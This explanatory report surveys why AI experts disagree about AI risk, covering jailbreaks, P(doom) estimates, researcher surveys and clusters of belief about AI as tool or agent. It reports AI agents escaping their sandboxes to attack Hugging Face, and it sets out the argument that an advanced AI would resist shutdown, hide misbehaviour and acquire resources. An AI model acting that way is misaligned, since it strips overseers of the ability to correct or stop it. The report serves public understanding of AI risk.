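# Why AI experts disagree about the threat, and how one expert can fear jailbreaks but not superintelligence

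## What jailbreaks, superintelligence and threat levels are

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree to an unusual degree about how dangerous it is. Some put the chance that it destroys humanity close to zero, others close to certainty. Many hold a view that fits neither extreme. A researcher may say that the safeguards on today's models fail whenever someone tries hard enough to get past them, but that she isn't worried about superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability. This can sound contradictory to an outsider, since people who can't make a chatbot follow its rules seem unlikely to control something much smarter.

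The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) takes roughly this mixed view in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He wrote in September that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, but will not wipe out the species by 2030. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind current AI, fits this view less closely. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he is not worried "at all" about extinction. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments, to hack the company Hugging Face. LeCun called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed", but he thinks better engineering would have prevented this, so he is scornful of present safeguards without being much alarmed by their failure.

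### How a model learns to refuse, and how refusal fails

A language model produces text one small piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of text. After this first training, it does not reliably refuse harmful requests, and may continue a question about making poison much as it would one about baking bread.

Developers therefore train the model again. They show it examples of the answers they want, have people or other models rate its answers, and adjust it to make highly rated answers more likely. The training includes requests that developers want the model to decline, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. Declining these requests has become more important as models have improved. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors,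 several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

This training gives the model a tendency to refuse. The tendency holds well for requests that resemble the practice examples and less well for others, and nobody can list in advance every input that the model will fail to refuse. Many developers also add separate filters that scan the model's inputs and outputs, but these can miss things too. A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. Writing one doesn't require access to the model's inner workings. Ordinary use of the product is often enough, so a jailbreak that one person finds can spread quickly.

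Unreliability is a model's tendency to fail unpredictably at tasks it often performs well. Bengio and colleagues call current performance "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Another example is a contract summary that includes a clause the contract does not contain. Unlike a jailbreak, unreliability needs no attacker. It also involves the model doing a task badly, whereas a jailbroken model that gives someone usable instructions for a crime is dangerous because it did the task well.

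Jailbreaks become more dangerous as the model becomes more capable, because the help they unlock is better, while unreliability becomes more dangerous as people hand over more work without checking it. The two faults overlap because refusals can also be unreliable. A model that declines a request one day may grant the same request the next, even if nobody tries to trick it.

### AGI, superintelligence and the two routes to disaster

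In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as skilled humans across most intellectual work, but others define it differently. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control a superintelligence, used the older definition in a 2024 interview, which is a system that can perform in any domain where a human can (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). He added that the models of that year were already smarter than an ordinary person when averaged over common human tasks, so by that measure AGI had arrived. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, set a much higher bar and asked respondents to think of AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Experts who agree about what current systems can do may therefore still disagree about whether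 AGI is already here or decades away.

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. No such system exists. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s of an "ultraintelligent machine". People who expect superintelligence soon often think it will come through an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI, ever faster and with little human help. Others don't think it is close. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News in September 2026 that current systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans.

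Most fears about powerful AI are of two kinds, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes as people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. Misuse is harm that people do using an AI system, for instance when a terrorist gets help with a pathogen. Loss of control is harm done by AI systems that act against human intentions and that nobody can stop or correct. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include unreliability and loss of control) and systemic risks, such as the effect on jobs.

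Jailbreaks are mainly a misuse risk, because a jailbreak requires a person who wants something the model should withhold. Worry about superintelligence is usually worry about loss of control, though it need not be. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence is the raw power it would confer and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to develop. He thinks many people wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk because they find a rogue machine implausible. If he is right, a person who says superintelligence does not worry her should specify whether she means what the machine might do on its own or what people might do with it.

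### What a P(doom) figure measures

P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The term began as slang on internet forums and reached the newspapers in 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation among the outcomes people count as doom, and says there is no standard method for calculating the probability. There are also no past cases to estimate it from, so each figure is one person's judgement about how soon powerful AI will come, how hard it is to control and how well governments will cope.

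TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported figures in April 2024 that ranged from below 0.01% for LeCun, at the low end, to 99.999999% for Yampolskiy, at the high end. The host of Yampolskiy's 2024 podcast interview introduced him at 99.99% with "many more nines". In October 2026, LeCun told Forlini he was still unworried, but he didn't give a number.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call such numbers "guesstimates", which is fair. Yet some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. Yampolskiy's first response, when his host asked for the probability that superintelligent AI destroys civilisation, was to ask over what period. (The host offered a hundred years.)

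Paul Christiano, who once led work on controlling language models at OpenAI, gives very different odds for different bad outcomes from AI. On 3 May 2023, Bove (2023) reported in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* that Christiano saw a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. Another newspaper's headline that day gave his odds of "doom" as 50%. A week earlier, he had written that he saw about a 50% chance of humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That figure includes futures in which people survive, and he put the chance of extinction at about 20%.

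Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, also has two published figures. In June 2024 he said that his own independent impression was above 50%, but that his estimate after taking everything into account was 10–20%. Growiec and Prettner list him at about 50%. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) cites the lower range. The table lists that range with three other statements, two of which appear in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

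| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | over 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | next three decades | Snoswell and colleagues |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Max Tegmark, physicist at MIT (2026) | "way above 50%" | humans lose control of AI | next few decades | CBS News |

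Hubinger's estimate implies a higher yearly risk than Hinton's, though the two look similar. Spread evenly, Hubinger's 10% in ten years is about 1% a year, and Hinton's 10–20% in thirty years is between a third and two thirds of that. Tegmark's figure assumes that companies race without restraint to build superintelligent robots, so someone who expects governments to stop the race could accept his number and still give a low one. A round 10% may also be a way to express uncertainty rather than the result of a calculation. Axios reports that inside the AI companies it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

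### Four things "threat level" can mean

An expert asked how big a threat AI is may answer with a probability, a severity, a date or a priority. Probability is how likely the harm is, and severity is how bad it would be. The probability given for a "catastrophe" depends a good deal on how severe a harm the word refers to. Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?* describes a forecasting project in which AI specialists put the chance of extinction at 3%, but the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity or more before 2100 at 12%.

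Dates cause more confusion, because people easily mistake "not soon" for "not likely". LeCun and Mitchell once took part in a public debate on whether AI poses an existential threat, and one spectator thought all four debaters kept drifting into arguments about how soon dangerous AI could arrive and whether language models could lead to it. *Munk AI debate*, the spectator's commentary, argues that if astronomers found a giant meteor on course to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat. This comparison helps clarify what "threat" means, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do now, because nobody can calculate the path of AI research the way astronomers can calculate a meteor's.

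Priority is how much money and attention the problem deserves compared with others. Field, borrowing from a classification by Yampolskiy, separates objections about priority ("too far away to be worth worrying about") from technical ones (future AIs will be tools without goals of their own). The distinction matters because a priority is a judgement about what to do, which can be foolish but can't be refuted by a single event as a forecast can.

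Suppose two experts agree on the probability, severity and date of an AI catastrophe. Both think AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, most likely around 2060. With about eight billion people alive, that comes to 400 million expected deaths. The first expert wants governments to halt advanced AI research now. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, supports her, arguing that even 5% is far more than enough to justify shutting down the field.

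The second expert would spend the money on jailbreaks, because this year criminals can exploit them and engineers can test a fix. He doubts that anyone can usefully prepare for a machine whose design is unknown. The first expert might reply that by the time the design is known, it will be too late to prepare. They could argue about this for a long time without either of them changing a forecast. If a reporter asked whether superintelligence worried them, she would probably say yes and he would probably say no.

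### Who counts as an expert

No superintelligence exists, so nobody has first-hand knowledge of it. Experts have first-hand knowledge only of things somewhat removed from superintelligence, which vary by field.

Machine-learning researchers design and train models, so they know how a system learns and where a method stops improving. This gives them good grounds to trust or doubt a particular technique. They learn less from this work about how a society would respond to machines more capable than people. Safety researchers study how AI goes wrong and how to keep it under control. Field found them more familiar with the arguments about future systems than his other respondents, and slightly less familiar with the harder parts of machine learning.

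Security testers attack models to find failures before criminals do, usually for the developer or a government body. They are the best available source of evidence on jailbreaks. A tester who has broken many models has seen directly that safeguards fail, but that work provides no evidence about whether AI will one day design its own successors.

Forecasters are generalists with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. They know how often confident predictions fail, but few of them have built an AI model. In the project that Luckbox describes, they put the chance of extinction below 1%, while the specialists put it at 3%. No one can yet say which group was more accurate.

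Company staff see models before the public does and hear what colleagues say in private. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus rejects that prediction, but he thought Coxon was well placed to report what people inside the companies believe, because Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years. Marcus saw less reason to treat such people as experts on how the world works outside their technical field. Staff also have money at stake. Axios notes that Coxon's warning came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Some readers took Hubinger's public support for the warning as marketing. People who are less alarmed can have financial interests too, as LeCun does in promoting his own company, AMI Labs.

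## Large surveys of AI researchers and what their wording changes

Journalists seek out people like Hinton, LeCun and Yampolskiy because they have strong opinions, so the figures these people give are a poor guide to what an ordinary AI researcher thinks. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed ordinary researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the newest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026.

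Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes the new round. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in these venues.

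### Forecast dates decades apart

Part of the survey is about high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, and closer to superintelligence. In 2024 the respondents as a group gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and hardly changed for six years, then dropped to 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT came out.

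*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an older poll in which the median respondent already gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050. The newest date may therefore be less of a break with the past than the AI Impacts series suggests, although the two polls asked different people.

The date also depends on the question. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the even-odds date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. This is odd, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found a gap of about 70 years in the 2023 survey and could not explain it. One of their guesses is that some respondents predicted when employers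 would adopt the machines, although respondents were told to consider only feasibility.

Even the question's format affected the answers. Half of the 2023 respondents estimated how many years it would take for machine intelligence to have a 50% chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years. The other half estimated the probability that it would arrive by fixed dates, and their combined answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. People can therefore cite the same survey to claim that researchers expect superhuman machines soon or that they don't.

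### Four questions about extinction

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. It gave each respondent one of three questions, at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all respondents also answered a more general question. They had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist one day, and divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Grace and colleagues report these results:

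| What respondents put a probability on | Number answering | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

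The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, so half of the respondents to the first question answered 5% or less. Even if everyone in that half had answered exactly 5%, the other half would have had to average over 27% to bring the mean up to 16.2%. A mean three times the median is a sign that many respondents gave small answers and a minority gave very large ones. The median doesn't reflect how large that minority's answers were, and the mean is higher than most respondents' answers.

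The 2024 answers are just as spread out. On the general question about future AI advances, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the lower and upper quartiles as 1% and 25%, so about a quarter of respondents saw a chance of 1% or less and another quarter saw a chance of 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a bit strong, since three quarters put the risk at 1% or higher, which would be alarming for any other technology.

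The second row of the table is puzzling if these numbers are treated as measurements. Extinction caused by humans failing to control AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the group that AI Impacts asked about the narrower event gave higher answers. The same thing happened in 2022 with much smaller groups, and the gap in 2023 is larger than chance would easily produce. No respondent gave contradictory answers, because each person saw only one version of the question. A likely explanation is that naming a specific way for things to go wrong makes disaster easier to imagine.

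The last row differs even more, though it comes from nearly the same people as the first three rows, whose pooled answers average about 17%. When they had to make their probabilities for good and bad outcomes add up to 100%, their mean for the worst outcome was 9%. Perhaps having to leave room for good outcomes made them estimate the bad ones more carefully.

Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so how a question is asked may affect them somewhat less.

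Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to AI Impacts' framing of the question. The table partly supports this objection because the mean changes a good deal with the wording, though the median was never below 5%. All four questions mention extinction, so comparing them can't show how many researchers would have brought it up themselves.

### Has the median doubled, and is it 10%?

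On the general question, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and the median can jump from one to the other when a small share of people change their answers. In 2023, slightly fewer than half of the respondents must have answered 10% or more, because the median was only 5%. In 2024, with the three versions pooled, 51% did. The response rate also fell between the two rounds, and a slightly different mix of respondents could have been enough to raise the median.

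Activists now cite the new number. In November 2026 Aaron Scher told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the median researcher in the AI Impacts surveys gives about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe.

His 10% figure is correct for the newest survey, but in the 2023 survey it applied only to respondents who were asked about losing control. The event he describes is also narrower than the one in the survey question, which covered extinction or permanent disempowerment. Someone who expects humans to survive under machine rule could answer 10% while thinking AI is unlikely to kill everyone. Christiano's separate figures for extinction and for a spoiled future show how much this distinction can matter.

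Scher's "if we keep building it" is not in the question either, and this error, unlike the last one, could understate the risk. A respondent who expects governments to step in before AI becomes too dangerous might give a low figure, but a much higher one if told to assume that nobody steps in. A careful version of the claim would be that in December 2024, the median researcher who replied saw a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

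### Which threats researchers worry about most

A single probability of disaster can't show whether researchers fear machines or the people who use them. The best large-sample evidence on this comes from a survey question about how much concern each of a list of scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The table gives the share of respondents in December 2024 who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, as reported in Portfolio. The middle column sorts the scenarios by the kinds of risk described in the first section.

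| Scenario | Kind of risk | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | misuse | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | misuse | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | misuse | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | misuse | 69–72% |
| AI makes economic inequality worse | systemic | 69–72% |
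| A powerful AI has wrongly set goals | loss of control | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | loss of control | 43% |

Researchers had much the same worries in 2023, when 1,345 of them rated eleven scenarios. False information ranked first at 86%, followed by manipulation of opinion at 79%, dangerous groups and authoritarian rulers at 73% each, and inequality at 71%.

About 70% of researchers consider misuse by dangerous groups a serious concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with the wrong goals, which is still a large share. Of the scenarios in the survey, misuse by dangerous groups is the closest to jailbreaks, because a group that wants help with a virus has to get past a model's refusals or find a model that has none.

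These answers don't show that researchers think loss of control is unlikely or minor. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario can seem concerning because it is probable or because it would be terrible, and the answers don't separate the two. Deepfakes may rank first just because they already exist. The question also covered only the next thirty years. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years of it. For someone who expects high-level machine intelligence in the 2040s, much of the danger from superintelligence falls outside the period the question covered.

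Other answers from 2023 fit the mixed view quite well. Grace and colleagues asked about 650 people how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, one of them to do with jailbreaks. For ten of the traits, the median answer was an even chance or better. The exception was taking actions to gain power. So the typical respondent thought jailbreaks would probably still be around in twenty years, but that power-seeking machines probably wouldn't have arrived. (The test is a generous one for jailbreaks, since a single vulnerable system would be enough.)

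Participants also read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for, which may not be what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Many seem to have agreed with Russell that the problem is serious without giving it the priority that safety researchers do.

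A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used a different method and had a less clear-cut result. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Misuse was again prominent, but so were risks that depend on how companies and countries compete.

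The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. The bar for a catastrophe is far lower here than in the AI Impacts surveys, which helps explain why this result sounds much worse than anything in them. The study's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a bad hurricane can cause financial losses that large.

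### How a ranking makes a worry disappear

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. To qualify, they had to have published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, and preprints, which are not yet peer reviewed, counted. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that 37.9% named misuse by people as the biggest risk of the next ten years. Another 28.2% named structural effects, such as power concentrated in a few companies, and 20.4% named misaligned AI, which pursues goals its designers did not intend.

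The sample is small, and these shares represent only 39, 29 and 21 people. The lead of misuse over structural effects could easily be due to chance, but its lead over misalignment probably isn't. The order is the same in the AI Impacts surveys, which is some reason to believe it.

In the same poll, however, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Only about a fifth of the sample picked misalignment as the biggest risk, so most of these people did not. Asking people to choose one risk may make them seem unconcerned about the one they would rank second.

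The effect is even stronger when researchers answer in their own words. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how the team sorted thousands of written answers by hand, and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The study's primary coder found the researchers' concerns more varied and immediate than talk of extinction would suggest.

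The share of researchers who worry about AI turning against human intentions is 46% when they rate each scenario separately, 20% when they pick the biggest risk, and 3% when they write down their main concern. The question format can't explain the whole drop, because the samples and exact wordings also differ. But the three results are compatible, since a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe can still write about deepfakes or jobs when asked what worries her most.

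Cybernews also defined its terms differently from AI Impacts. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, at least as well as a well-educated person. By that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, while 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Superintelligence only had to be far better than the best human experts in a wide range of fields, rather than in essentially all of them, which may be why 5.9% said it exists too.

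*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those questioned want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That total combines the 39.2% who wanted it slower with the 15.7% who wanted a temporary halt. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% said that faster global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose slower progress, and 29% chose the current speed. Researchers may have become more cautious since then, especially after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, but the two polls can't establish this because they asked different people different questions.

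### Who chooses to answer

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about doom. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the newspaper defined doom as advanced AI causing human extinction before 2050, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, gave the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak.

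Three high answers from one university are not strong evidence about Nordic experts in general, because colleagues influence one another. The more useful finding may be that a third group said nobody knows enough to give an estimate. AI Impacts' averages cannot represent this view. Of the 1,580 people in the 2024 sample, 1,489 gave a probability on one of the extinction questions, and some of them may have had little confidence in their answer.

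A study at Harvard shows how much survey results depend on who takes part. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk that Soares gave in March 2026 about his book with Yudkowsky. Of the about 180 people who came, 89 completed a survey both before and after the talk. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. The median among AI researchers was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

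The question had changed slightly. The audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and had to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which is close to Scher's "if we keep building it". This probably raised the answers, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, and AI had also improved since the earlier surveys. But they think self-selection played a part, and their data support this. Before the talk, people who had read a lot about the risk did not give significantly different answers from people who had read little, but both groups had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

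Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey that used the same wording.

The best-known evidence about company staff, whom AI Impacts has trouble reaching, also has a selection problem. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, covers video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he himself considers absurdly high. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and admits that those who agreed to appear were mostly people with something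 to say.

AI Impacts has tried harder than any of these to avoid attracting only worried researchers. In 2023 it described the topic vaguely in its invitation and offered $50 to everyone who took part. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, and her colleagues then looked for signs that people with unusual views had been more likely to respond, and found none that would change the results much. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says people have underrated the method because they misunderstood it.

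She has a point, but a 10% response rate still leaves a lot of doubt. If the 90% who did not answer in 2024 would have given an average of 5%, the average for everyone invited would be about 6% instead of 18%. We have no particular reason to think the people who didn't answer are that calm, and they could equally be more worried. The survey is good evidence that well over a thousand published researchers see a real chance of disaster (even 1% is a lot), and weaker evidence about the exact average in the field.

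### Whether one person holds both views

We can't tell from these averages how common the mixed view is. If 70% of researchers worried about misuse and 46% worried about an AI with the wrong goals, the smaller group could fall entirely within the larger one or overlap with it only in part.

If 70% of the 2024 respondents were seriously concerned about dangerous groups and only 46% about wrong goals, then between 24% and 54% were seriously concerned about the first but not the second. The upper limit is 54% because that is everyone who wasn't seriously concerned about wrong goals. This is only a rough match for the mixed view, since a person can worry about engineered viruses without having any opinion on jailbreaks, and none of the scenarios in the table is about unreliability.

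In the 2023 survey, about 55% of the respondents who got the question thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. But 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. These shares add up to more than 100%, so even allowing for some sampling error, a fair number of researchers must hold both opinions. They may think that the public fears the wrong things, or fears the right thing for bad reasons. Finding out which beliefs go together requires comparing each person's answers, as Field did with his 111 experts.

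## A survey of 111 experts that found two clusters of belief

Field wanted to know which beliefs about AI lie behind the disagreement over catastrophic risk. He asked experts how much they agreed with nine statements, rather than asking for a probability of disaster, and then checked which answers tended to go together. He published the results in January 2025.

He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Academics made up 66% of the respondents, people in industry 16% and safety researchers 9%. These percentages fit a total of 86 better than 111, probably because some respondents stopped partway through (87 reached the final third of the survey). With that total, only about eight would be safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey, so they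 are a poor guide to what safety researchers in general think.

### Where the nine statements came from

The statements are based on objections that other AI researchers raised a few years earlier. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers, 92 of them chosen at random from submissions to two big machine-learning conferences. Gates presented them with the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates also presented the argument that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

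According to *Interviews*, the project's website, the researchers were split on both arguments. Some of those who disagreed thought testing would catch the problems before release, or that engineers would solve them as part of their normal work. Others pointed out that humans don't reliably do what other humans want either, and society copes. Seventeen of the 97 mentioned being more concerned about people misusing AI than about AI with the wrong aims.

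Field transcribed 42 of these interviews and used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to extract the main objections. He turned the nine most common into statements, some supporting the worried side and some opposing it. This was a sensible way to avoid testing only the objections he happened to think of. But because the objections were replies to arguments about very advanced AI, none of the statements is about jailbreaks or the everyday failures of current models.

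The table shows the share of respondents who agreed with each statement and the average answer in each group, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A "moral patient" is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. "AGI" here means AI that outdoes the best human scientists, which is Field's demanding definition.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
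|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
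| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

### The tool view and the agent view

Experts who think future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Field calls this cluster "AI as a controllable tool" (the tool view). In the opposing cluster, the agent view, experts expect advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents who leaned towards the tool view also wanted AGI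 to be built sooner.

The main theoretical reason to expect self-preservation drives is instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their main goal is. Suppose an AI runs a port and its only goal is to move as many containers as possible. It can't move containers while it is switched off, and it could move more with more computers and money. If it plans well enough, it will therefore resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, even though nobody gave it either aim and it has no fear of death. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose goal is to cure a disease.

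The argument assumes that the AI has a goal, and someone with the tool view can object to that assumption. One of Field's respondents wrote that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and that current language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". A system that only answers questions has no plan that a shutdown would interrupt. The usual reply is that developers will supply the goals, because an AI that can carry out a long job on its own is worth more than one that only answers questions.

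The off-switch question is whether people could still shut down an advanced AI that misbehaves. For someone with the tool view, the switch is a sufficient safeguard, as it would be with a faulty lathe. Someone with the agent view would answer that an AI able to foresee the shutdown has a reason to prevent it, perhaps by hiding the behaviour that would prompt it. Field's respondents differed widely on this. Those who wanted AGI soon gave the statement about turning AIs off an average of 3.4, and those who never wanted it built gave it 1.8.

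The clusters are groups of beliefs, not groups of people. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.25, knowing one of a person's answers makes the other only slightly easier to guess. Some statements hardly belong to either cluster. For example, people's answers about whether AIs may be moral patients were only weakly related to their other answers.

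The averages in the table also suggest that the two views differ less about AI's drives than their names imply. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than academics to expect self-preservation drives (3.71 against 3.35). The groups differed much more on whether we can always turn AIs off (1.29 against 2.93) and whether the risks are overstated (1.57 against 3.27). Many academics seem to accept that advanced AI may try to preserve itself, but expect people to be able to manage it. This interpretation is tentative because the sample included so few safety researchers, but it fits the objections about testing and engineering that Gates had heard in 2022.

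### Experts who agree with both sides

Of Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least 20% agreed with both statements (77 + 43 − 100). The overlap would be about 33% if the two answers were unrelated, but they belong to opposing clusters, so the true figure is probably between 20% and 33%.

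These people aren't contradicting themselves. A researcher who hears colleagues talk about a 50% chance of extinction, but thinks the chance is closer to 2%, could reasonably say both that the risk is overstated and that her field should take it seriously.

At least 19% of respondents agreed both that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, by a similar sum (77 + 42 − 100). This combination is closer to the mixed view. If they meant both answers literally, they have in mind a catastrophe that doesn't require AGI, such as an attack by people using weaker systems. But the second statement doesn't specify a kind of catastrophe, and it is easy to agree with because few people want to be on record saying researchers should ignore catastrophes.

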